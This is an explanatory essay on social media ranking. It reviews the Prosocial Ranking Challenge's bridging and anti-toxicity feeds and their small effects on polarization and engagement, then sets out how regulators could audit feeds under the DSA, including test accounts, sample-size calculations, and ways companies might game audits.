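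Without that access, researchers can only check whether the feed behaves roughly as they would expect from the code. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), found that the algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. This is consistent with a ranker built on engagement, but also with almost any set of weights. They also counted the likes weeks later, so some tweets may have had none because the algorithm had hidden them.

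The dates make it even harder to match the experiments to the published code. Milli and colleagues collected their tweets before Twitter published its code, and the extension experiment took place more than a year after. Only the feed-switching study began within a few months of a code release, and all three came before the Grok-based system. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X today.

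Frequent releases do give outsiders something new to test. When X raises the penalty for "not interested", as it appears to have done in late 2026, researchers can compare the feeds of volunteers who use the button with those of volunteers who don't. Unwanted topics should become rarer for the first group soon after the change. If they don't, the researchers have reason to question whether X is using the published weight.

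## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The three experiments on X covered only that platform, and the longest lasted about seven weeks. In January 2024, Stray and colleagues launched a bigger test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which offered $60,000 in prizes for new ways to rank posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Psychologists use "prosocial" to describe behaviour meant to help others or strengthen relationships. The organisers announced that teams had submitted 21 entries and academic judges had picked eight finalists.

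The organizers tested three of the finalists' rankings and added two built on software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw helped pay to test those two, and some of its staff co-wrote the March 2026 paper by Stray and colleagues that reported the results. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the American presidential election and inauguration.

### Bridging as a goal for ranking

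Several of the rankings aim for bridging, which means giving a higher rank to content that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans see two posts. Post A gets likes from 90 Democrats and no Republicans, while post B gets 40 likes from each side. A ranker that adds up likes puts A first, by 90 to 80. A bridging ranker can instead score each post by the number of likes from the side that liked it less, which puts B first, by 40 to 0. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, its system for attaching corrections to posts.

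Each group of participants, or arm, received one ranking. The "Diverse Approval" arm received the one closest to this definition. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Democrat and the average Republican would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranker removed every post about political or social issues and added posts on such issues that scored at least 3 with both sides, so a post that scored 5 with one side and 2 with the other did not qualify. If qualifying posts made up less than 15% of a batch, the ranker added more. The researchers did not systematically check the model's estimates.

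"Uprank Bridging" scored posts and comments by their wording instead. Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores text, estimated how strongly each one showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranker sorted items by the average. The team dropped a seventh quality, nuance, because the software's measure of it mostly picked out long comments. This is bridging in a looser sense, since the score doesn't depend on whether both sides like the item. A compassionate post about migrants could rank highly even if most Republicans disliked it.

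"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for hostile language:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion term covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity term averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. If post A scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity, its total is 0.2. If post B scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, its total is 0.3. Uprank Bridging would put A first, but the version with penalties would put B first. Both Jigsaw rankers moved items by about 15 places in a list of 50, without adding or removing any.

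The two remaining arms changed the supply of posts. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used posts that a participant would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and posts they would probably agree with from sources they usually disagreed with. The rationale was that people overestimate how extreme and how alike their opponents are. "Add News" inserted news from 95 outlets that rating services consider reliable, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day, without removing any posts. Half of the selection came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right. The ranker then matched stories to topics already in the person's feed.

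A browser extension made the changes, as in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The control group's posts passed through the same server with the same delay, so slower pages cannot explain any difference.

### What changed

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, finds more evidence that redesigns change what people are recommended than that they reduce polarization. Stray and colleagues surveyed participants when they joined, in the week before the election, and again before the inauguration. The table shows the effects for all five arms together.

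| Outcome | Effect | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations | Yes |
| User experience | −0.038 | Yes |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 | No |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | No |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | No |
| Belief that opponents support violence | +0.018 | No |
| Empathy with the other side | +0.012 | No |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | Yes |
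| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | Yes |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | Yes |

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel toward each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. The gap in warmth, which averaged about 40 points out of 100, shrank by about 1.5 points. On its own, this change is significant only at the weaker 10% level. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling warmer toward the other side, and the rest from feeling cooler toward their own.

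The authors note that 1.5 points is close to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, though the 2.1 covered only feelings about the other party.

The user experience index combines people's answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something "bad for the world". The score got worse, which could mean more bad experiences or fewer good ones.

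Wellbeing hardly changed, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.035 standard deviations. Ranking might still be able to make people happier, because none of the five rankings was designed to improve wellbeing. Four were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth, Add News, was meant to improve knowledge of the news. The lack of an effect on knowledge is therefore more disappointing, although judging whether five recent headlines were true is a rather coarse test of what participants learned in three months.

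The claim in the paper's title that polarization can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement" is true of X but not of Facebook. Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7%. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but Facebook in 2020 weakened its own demotion of "bad for the world" posts after visits fell. The gain on X was about 11%, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that platforms have not necessarily found the best available balance between profit and the public good. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the challenge team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

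### Comparing the arms

A dagger marks effects that are significant at the 5% level. The first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations and the last two in minutes a day.

| Arm | Polarization | User experience | Facebook time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
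| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

Add News shows the trade-off between a social goal and users' experience most clearly, since it had the largest falls in both polarization and the experience index. The team suggests that negative news upsets people, and that unfamiliar posts may have replaced ones they valued. The second explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better, because Add News removed nothing, although its inserted stories did push other posts further down. The team also says it had no real chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first, so some of the damage might be avoidable.

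The ranking called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without detectably worsening user experience, but the trial cannot establish that it is a better choice for a platform than the other rankings. Its estimated effect on polarization is 0.027 larger than that of Uprank Bridging, and the margin of error on each estimate is more than 0.03. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team planned for arms large enough to detect an effect of 0.1, more than twice the largest effect it found.

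All five estimates for polarization are negative, which the authors see as a hint that many different rankings might work. This is weaker support than it sounds, because all five arms share one control group. If people in that group became more polarized by chance, all five rankings would look beneficial.

The evidence for bridging itself is even weaker. Neither Uprank Bridging nor Diverse Approval had a significant effect on polarization. The Jigsaw ranking that did have one also demoted hostility, which Piccardi and colleagues had already found to reduce polarization, and Add News did not select posts for bridging. The arm that followed the definition of bridging most closely was also the one that reduced time spent on X, by about half a minute a day.

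### How firm the results are

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan the team registered before the trial, lists ten primary outcomes. The team reports significant effects on three: polarization, user experience and active time. If no ranking had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be about 40%. A strict correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the decline in user experience would remain significant at that level, but the fall in polarization would not. This correction is harsh on polarization because it treats the trial's main target as one of ten equal outcomes. Even so, the best-supported finding about attitudes and experiences is that people liked their feeds slightly less.

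The result for active time has two further problems. The registered measure was total active time across the three platforms, and its fall of about 11 seconds a day was not significant at the 5% level. The plan allowed for results by platform only as a breakdown of that total.

The figures for all arms together are also almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw arms alone, which should not happen if the other three count equally. A simple average of the five arms gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of 0.29 on Facebook. The paper does not explain the similarity. One possible reason is that the statistical model compares people whose changes began on the same day. The control group had the same start date as the Jigsaw arms, so most participants in the three later arms may have had no control participants to be compared with.

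The finding on polarization comes from roughly 5,000 people, although the paper gives its sample as 9,386. The main table of arms adds up to 9,709, which the supplement shows is the number of participants who supplied data through the extension. Of these, 9,386 also completed the first survey. To measure a change in attitudes, the researchers needed a later answer as well, and only 53% gave one.

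More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but about 45% of them are missing from the main sample, most of whom removed it within a week. Feeds stayed the same for at least 14 days after each person joined, so these people left before any ranking could affect them and their departure does not bias the comparison. Later survey response rates were similar across arms. The remaining participants may still be unusual, since they used Chrome on a computer and let researchers watch their feeds for months in return for a few dollars. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* put the total cost at almost $1 million, so few independent teams could repeat the trial with a better sample.

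About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This imbalance probably had little effect on the polarization result, since polarization fell by an estimated 0.026 among them and 0.032 among the rest. User experience fell by 0.050 among Democratic-leaning participants and 0.015 among the others, so a balanced sample might have shown a slightly smaller decline. The platforms people used may matter more. Among participants who had not used X just before the trial, polarization fell by only 0.015, which was not statistically significant, though that group was also smaller.

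The paper describes a six-month experiment that probably captured the effects after people had settled into their new feeds, but the surveys cover less time. The Jigsaw rankings began on 6 September, but the other three did not reach Facebook until 21 October, one to two weeks before people answered the pre-election survey. The published estimates combine that survey (5,700 responses) with the January one (3,739), so the main result on polarization is partly an early effect.

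Perspective API, the service that scored the posts in the Jigsaw arms, will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun those arms exactly. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the many researchers who relied on the service. A regulator that wrote such a score into a rule would need to keep its own copy of the software.

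### Would a platform see larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopts one of these rankings, because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The extension recorded about nine minutes of use a day across the three platforms, yet half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. They reason that if a ranking has any effect, applying it to the whole feed should have a larger one.

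Their second reason is that people influence one another. Someone who feels less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. The third is that creators, including journalists and politicians, would start to write for the new ranking. Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that creators do respond to changes in ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, likewise argues that people learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can see.

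The trial tested none of the three. The argument about creators could also count against the new rankings. During the trial, people wrote posts for the platforms' usual algorithms, so nobody had a reason to deceive the classifiers. If Facebook rewarded personal stories and compassion, a campaign could present its attack on immigrants as a touching story about a crime victim, and the software might promote the kind of post it was supposed to demote.

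In its summary, the team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Other ways to reduce polarization, such as a single conversation or an advertisement, shift the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect fades. A platform can leave a ranking switched on, but it is unknown whether the effect would last or grow over several years. The researchers did not survey participants again after removing the extension.

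Some members of the team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on the social network Bluesky use prosocial feeds. It could show how the rankings work on phones and whether people keep choosing them. But people who pick such a feed may already dislike political fights, so the team would still need to assign some volunteers at random to measure the feed's effect.

### Who decides that people should be less polarized?

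In this case a few dozen academics and engineers decided. The judges marked entries partly for "desirability", meaning whether the change seemed like a good idea. Participants gave consent and could remove the extension at any time. The screening survey told them that the researchers were "trying to make a better user experience", but participants reported that their experience got slightly worse. Users would have less say if a platform made such a ranking the default. The organizers liked the idea of user control but did not test it, partly because so few people use controls.

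Stray and colleagues answer that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not eliminate it or enforce agreement. They take this aim from conflict resolution and from agonistic democratic theory, which treats political opponents as legitimate adversaries. They therefore measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, and did not try to change anyone's opinion on abortion or taxes.

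Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarization looks like a central threat to democracy only if one ignores inequality, because political groups differ in power, and that some polarization can even strengthen democracy. Under the scoring formula, a post that angrily accuses the police of covering up a killing loses points for moral outrage, even if the accusation is true, while a calm denial keeps its points. People with more to be angry about would therefore lose more of their audience. The distinction between destructive and constructive conflict is sensible, but software that detects anger cannot determine whether the anger is justified.

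It is also unclear whether affective polarization is the right thing to reduce. The paper acknowledges that some scholars find little evidence that it leads people to support political violence or undemocratic practices. In the trial, people became slightly less polarized, but their support for partisan violence did not detectably change. A government that wants to prevent violence would need evidence that changing the ranking reduces violence. It would also have to explain why the measured drop in polarization is an improvement, since part of it came from people liking their own party less.

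A ranking based on approval from both sides is easier to defend than a list of virtues chosen by researchers, and much easier to defend than China's duty to spread positive energy, because no official has to specify which opinions are acceptable. This defence only works if real Democrats and Republicans do the approving, which they did not do in the Diverse Approval arm. Even if they did, the ranking would demote views that neither party likes, including any that later turn out to be right.

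## How an outside body could test a feed against its goal

The researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested rankings that they controlled. A regulator checking a company's feed is in a weaker position, because the company controls the ranking, keeps the records and may have to pay a fine if the feed fails. Suppose a law bars platforms from showing ever more body-image videos to teenagers who linger on them. Before a regulator can test a feed against this rule, someone has to decide how large an increase counts as "ever more", which teenagers the rule covers and what to compare their feeds with.

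### From a rule to a measurable claim

One measurable version of the rule uses two new accounts registered to 14-year-olds in the same country. The tester scrolls through 600 videos on each, watching every body-image video to the end on the "lingering" account and swiping past all of them on the "skipping" account. In the last 200 videos, the lingering account's share of body-image videos may be at most five percentage points higher than the skipping account's.

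Comparing two accounts at the same time keeps the inspector from blaming the company for a dieting trend that reaches everyone in January. But a company could pass the test by filling both feeds with body-image videos, so the rule also needs to cap these videos at, say, 15% of any teenager's feed.

Lawmakers could choose other numbers, but they have to choose them before the test. An inspector who sets the threshold after seeing the results can pass or fail any company. For the same reason, the inspector should decide in advance what counts as a body-image video, how many accounts to use and when to stop. Several people should independently label the same sample of videos, so that the inspector can report how often they agreed.

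The inspector then has to get access to the feed and test it repeatedly, because companies update their rankers so often that a pass in March is weak evidence about the feed in June. A regulator could run a small version of the test every month and a larger one after each major update.

### Test accounts

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came close to running this test on TikTok. They ran the mobile app on software that imitates Android phones, and chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. For each topic, an account searched for videos, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching only those on the topic. The fitness account received 76 fitness videos, while an account that skipped everything received three.

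Their main innovation was a way to copy accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about an account's viewing and sent the same data from new accounts, which TikTok then treated as if they had watched the same videos. One copy can keep watching a topic while another skips it. Because the copies start with the same history, any difference between their feeds that is too large to be chance must come from what they did next.

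In a trial with cooking videos, the topic filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for accounts that began skipping and 4.75% for accounts that tapped "not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before tapping, so the tap had more effect than the viewing. That seems to conflict with the European Commission's view that TikTok puts viewing time first. But the effect did not always last after accounts stopped tapping. In five of 15 longer runs across the three topics, accounts that stopped tapping and only watched then received significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept tapping. Accounts that switched from skipping to watching likewise received significantly more than accounts that kept skipping in 11 of 15 runs.

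A test of the body-image rule should leave out the initial search, since a teenager who searches for diet videos has asked for them. It would also need a better way to label videos. Kaplan and colleagues gave ChatGPT each video's caption, hashtags and creator profile, but not the video itself. Human raters who saw the same text agreed with 99.2% of its fitness labels, but it missed 11.5% of the videos they labelled as fitness. Both ChatGPT and the raters would probably miss a video of a very thin model captioned "Tuesday".

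Test accounts are also expensive to run. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audited advertising on TikTok using simulated adolescents, covered four topics in one location for ten days. Its accounts needed constant human supervision and powerful computers to analyse videos as they played. Each account had a single interest and a short history, unlike most real teenagers. Tests like these can show that lingering on videos changes the feed for such accounts, but not how many teenagers have a similar feed.

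### Evidence from real users

Researchers can learn what real teenagers see by asking them to donate their data. Under EU data protection law, people can request a copy of the data a company holds about them and pass it on. Volunteers can also install software that records their feeds, as they did for the 2023 crowdsourced audit of Twitter. With enough donations, an inspector could estimate how common long runs of body-image videos are. Donated data are weaker evidence of what causes those runs, because a teenager who lingers on diet videos may also search for them and follow their creators. The volunteers may also not be typical of teenagers, and those with eating disorders may be the least willing to share what they watch.

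A company's internal records cover every user, and the European Commission obtained TikTok's records for its 2026 case. An inspector who relies on such records has to make sure they are complete. One way is to collect a few hundred viewing histories donated by users and check that every video in them also appears in the company's logs.

An experiment run by the company under outside supervision could show whether a limit on body-image videos makes teenagers feel better, which neither donations nor logs can show. TikTok could randomly assign half of its teenage users a limit of one body-image video in ten and the other half a limit of one in twenty. Every teenager would then have some protection, whereas a tenth of TikTok's American users had none in 2022. The supervisor would register in advance which outcome the trial would measure and how long it would last, check the random assignment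 and survey the teenagers directly. It would also need a dated list of all other ranking changes, which the academics who studied Facebook in 2020 did not publish. The continuous holdouts that KGI proposes would regularly provide regulators with such evidence.

Inspecting the code is the most direct way to find out whether the limit exists. An inspector might find a rule that allows one body-image video in ten, but would still have to check that the company's classifier recognizes those videos and that the servers run the same code. The auditor of Meta's 2026 settlement should have enough access to do both.

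### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

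A company may choose and pay its auditor, but the auditor can still fail it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. After the first failed audit, Pornhub still refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir also note that this year's audits and risk reports do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe. The audits and reports compare a company's measures with the risks named in the law. An auditor could run the body-image test under Article 37, but the DSA has no threshold like the five points above, so the auditor would have to set one.

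Article 40 lets regulators demand data from the same platforms and have them explain how their recommenders work. It also gives researchers access to public data under paragraph 12, such as posts and their like counts, and to non-public data under paragraph 4. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of non-public data. A test of the body-image rule would need the non-public data, because public data cannot show who received a video. Article 40 applies only to services the European Commission has designated as very large, so researchers cannot use it to get data from smaller platforms, even those popular with teenagers (European Commission, 2025).

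Platforms decide on requests for public data themselves. By one count, X has rejected about three quarters of the requests it received, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The regulator in the country where a platform is based decides on requests for non-public data. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, whose *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains its role.

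Researchers must meet strict conditions to get data from platforms. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, they must disclose their funding, promise to publish their results, meet security standards, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere and apply separately for each platform. Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS said in a September lecture that researchers also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*).

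The procedure, the law's strongest tool for independent researchers, opened in October 2025. In March 2026, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) described one team's rejection in the first wave of decisions. On 19 May, European officials met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that by 20 May researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained access. In mid-September, almost a year after the procedure opened, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any requests.

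### How many people a test needs

The body-image test measures exposure. Finding out whether a limit improves how teenagers feel about their bodies takes far more people, because the effect on any one person may be tiny. Suppose it is 0.027 standard deviations, the average effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. With two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is

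n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.027, n is about 21,500. Halving the effect quadruples n.

Surveying the teenagers before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation between them existed before the trial began. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample size, n, by 1 − r².

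| Effect | No earlier survey | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 13,800 | 7,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 250 | 140 |

These are the numbers of people in each group who must answer the final survey. At the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's response rate of 53%, getting 7,800 answers per group would require recruiting nearly 15,000 people for each. Stray and colleagues had 2,729 people in their control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 in each other group, much too few to detect an effect of 0.027 for a single ranking.

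A trial with 30,000 users is small for TikTok but would be hard for an outside team to pay for, which is a good reason to make companies run such trials under supervision. The supervisor has to set the number of users. With 500 teenagers in each group and no survey before the trial, a company would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were 0.18 standard deviations or larger. It could then truthfully report "no significant harm" even if the feed did a good deal of harm.

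A large change in exposure is much easier to detect. Suppose an inspector runs five lingering and five skipping accounts, and every lingering account receives more body-image videos than any skipping account. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, so if lingering made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. The inspector should count accounts rather than videos, because one early video can influence the next hundred the account receives.

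### Cen and Shah's statistical audit

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a general test for rules that require a recommender to behave similarly for two inputs, such as two users who are identical except for their sexual orientation or, in this case, their lingering. The auditor needs only "black-box" access, meaning the ability to supply inputs and see the resulting feeds. The test doesn't require the code or any real person's data, and it still works after the company changes its software.

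The auditor estimates a statistical description of each feed and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If the description is just the share of body-image videos, the feed fails when

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≥ 2 × 3.84 / m

Here p is the share for the skipping account, q is the share for the lingering account and m is the number of videos from each. The 3.84 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. If p is 10% and q is 15%, the left side is 0.028. The feed passes with 200 videos from each account, when the right side is 0.038, but fails with 400, when the right side is 0.019. The shares that Kaplan and colleagues found for fitness, 1.5% and 38%, give 9.0 on the left, so that feed fails by a wide margin.

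Cen and Shah connect the test to people's decisions. They imagine a "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed more closely than anyone else's. If a recommender passes, it should be hard to tell even from this person's decisions which of the two feeds they saw. This is an appealing way to limit a feed's influence without collecting data on users, but it depends on a mathematical model of how people form beliefs. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, so we don't yet know how well real users fit the model.

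The test would need some changes for the body-image rule. It looks for any difference, so with enough videos it would fail a feed whose gap was well under five points. It also assumes that the videos in a feed are independent draws, but TikTok reacts to every swipe, so false alarms could be more common than 5%. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. Even at a 5% rate, an auditor who runs independent tests on 20 pairs of accounts has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the company has done nothing wrong. To address this, Cen and Shah suggest failing the company only if more than a set share of pairs fail.

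They also find that a company can pass more easily by making feeds more varied, and they welcome this incentive. In the simple version above, though, the test is most lenient when half of the skipping account's feed is body-image videos. With 200 videos, it then allows a gap of up to 9.8 points, compared with 5.9 when the share is 10%, which is another reason to set a ceiling.

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, suggest comparing a user's feed with a baseline of what the user would see without filtering. On Twitter, this could be the chronological timeline. TikTok's For You feed has no obvious equivalent because most of its videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow, but the version without profiling that the DSA requires might work as the baseline.

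### Passing the test without complying

A company can cheat by recognizing test accounts and giving them a less harmful feed. An account with no friends that runs on a simulated phone and watches every diet video to the end is easy to spot. Inspectors can make test accounts harder to detect by using real phones, older accounts and less regular behaviour. Martin reported that the European Commission, which keeps its methods secret for this reason, spent two and a half years developing its tools. Inspectors can also compare test accounts with feeds donated by real users. If body-image videos make up 30% of the feeds of teenagers who linger on them but 8% of the feeds of similar test accounts, inspectors can ask the company to explain the difference.

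A company can also game a test by cleaning up only what the inspectors look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advert library for scam adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. This made the library look cleaner and spared Meta the expense of checking all its advertisers. A company that knew which hashtags an inspector counted could similarly remove the body-image videos that used them and leave the others. It could also improve everyone's feed only until the test ended, so inspectors should keep some accounts running after the official end date.

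Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company would need to change to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor checks whether a model treats two groups equally by asking it 400 yes-or-no questions, 200 about each group. If the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit, the company can hide the excess by changing two answers, because 1% of 200 is two. A larger gap takes more changes. If body-image videos made up 15 percentage points more of the lingering account's feed and the limit were five, the company would have to replace 20 of that account's 200 videos.

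An auditor can include questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from an ordinary user account. If 20 of the 400 questions are of this kind, the chance of catching a company that changes answers is about 10% if it changes two and 64% if it changes 20. This works only if the company can't tell which questions the auditor can check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies other ways an auditor can use what it already knows to detect false answers.

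Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a method that makes a company falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of hiding unfairness, so the auditor is more likely to catch it. The company answers far more questions than the auditor needs and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up a selection of them, using encryption so that the company can't learn which ones. For a feed, the auditor could ask the company to rank videos for thousands of invented viewing histories. The company could still use a separate ranker designed to pass the audit for all of them, so the auditor would also need some known answers from real feeds.

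A company may also improve its score without bringing the feed closer to its goal. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider a platform that can choose between equivalent versions of the same item. Suppose a classifier gives a diet video a harm score of 0.9 when its caption is "what I eat in a day" and 0.1 when the caption is "Tuesday". The platform can cut the video's measured harm by almost 90% by using the second caption, but teenagers still see the same video.

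Their remedy is to group equivalent versions and give each one the highest score in its group, so that "Tuesday" also gets 0.9. In one of their examples, every group of harmful items has at least one version that scores 0.85 or more. If the average score of all recommendations is at most 0.20, harmful items can make up no more than 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of the recommendations. Without the remedy, the lowest score for a harmful version is 0.10, and the same calculation gives 200%, so the share of harmful items has no effective limit. The guarantee covers only versions that the auditor has grouped in advance, so it would not stop a switch from diet videos to gym videos. Burnat and Davidson tested it only on invented data.

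The auditor may be dishonest too, which is a particular worry when the company chooses and pays it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes having each auditor report many times and comparing new reports with that auditor's own record rather than with other auditors' reports, so an honest auditor with unusual results isn't penalized. An auditor who lied consistently from the start might be harder to catch. Regulators could address this by assigning auditors themselves.

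### Checking a ranker that stays secret

Companies have some good reasons to keep their rankers secret, since spammers could exploit the details and rivals could copy them. A trusted inspector can examine the system without publishing it. TikTok has such an arrangement in the United States, where a joint venture took charge of the recommender in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture. The venture promised to retrain the recommender on American users' data and store it in the cloud of Oracle, a software company. Oracle also helps review the source code and checks whether the venture follows its national security terms.

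Under this arrangement, Oracle can inspect both the code and the computers that run it, while people reading X's code can't inspect the computers. But Oracle owns 15% of the joint venture, so it profits from the business it is checking. Its task is also limited to protecting national security, so it could correctly report that nobody in Beijing was controlling the feed even if the feed was showing teenagers one diet video after another. An inspector for the body-image rule would need the same access, a written standard, the right to publish its findings and no stake in the company.

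Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would reduce the need for trust. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a type that is short and that anyone can check in much less time than the original calculation takes to run.

A company would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of its model and weights that it could not later match to a different model. Each time it ranked a set of videos, it could produce a proof that the committed model had put them in that order. In the earlier two-video example, it could prove that the model had ranked B above A without disclosing the weights. It could also prove that the number of videos labelled "body image" was below the ceiling.

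The proof would not show that the labels were right. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* makes a similar point about audits, where a proof can confirm a calculation but not that the auditor's inputs match the model's real answers. A company could label a diet video "cooking", leave suitable videos out of the pool or show the user a different list from the one covered by the proof. Software on the user's phone could catch a substituted list by comparing the screen with the list in the proof. Inspectors would still have to look at videos to catch wrong labels and omissions.

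The other obstacle is that producing a proof takes much more computation than the ranking itself, although checking one takes little. Godinot and colleagues warn that this overhead may be significant. It grows with the number of items the model scores. X's 2023 system began with roughly 1,500 posts per request, so proving every feed for every user looks unrealistic.

A company could instead commit to all its feeds and prove only those an inspector then picked at random. If it had broken the rules in 1% of feeds, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those feeds 95% of the time. Secure chips that certify which software they are running might be cheaper, but the public would have to trust their manufacturer.

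Even a complete set of valid proofs and an honest inspector could not establish whether the ceiling achieved its goal. TikTok could keep every teenager's feed below the ceiling, but the teenagers might feel no better about their bodies, or might watch the same videos on Instagram.
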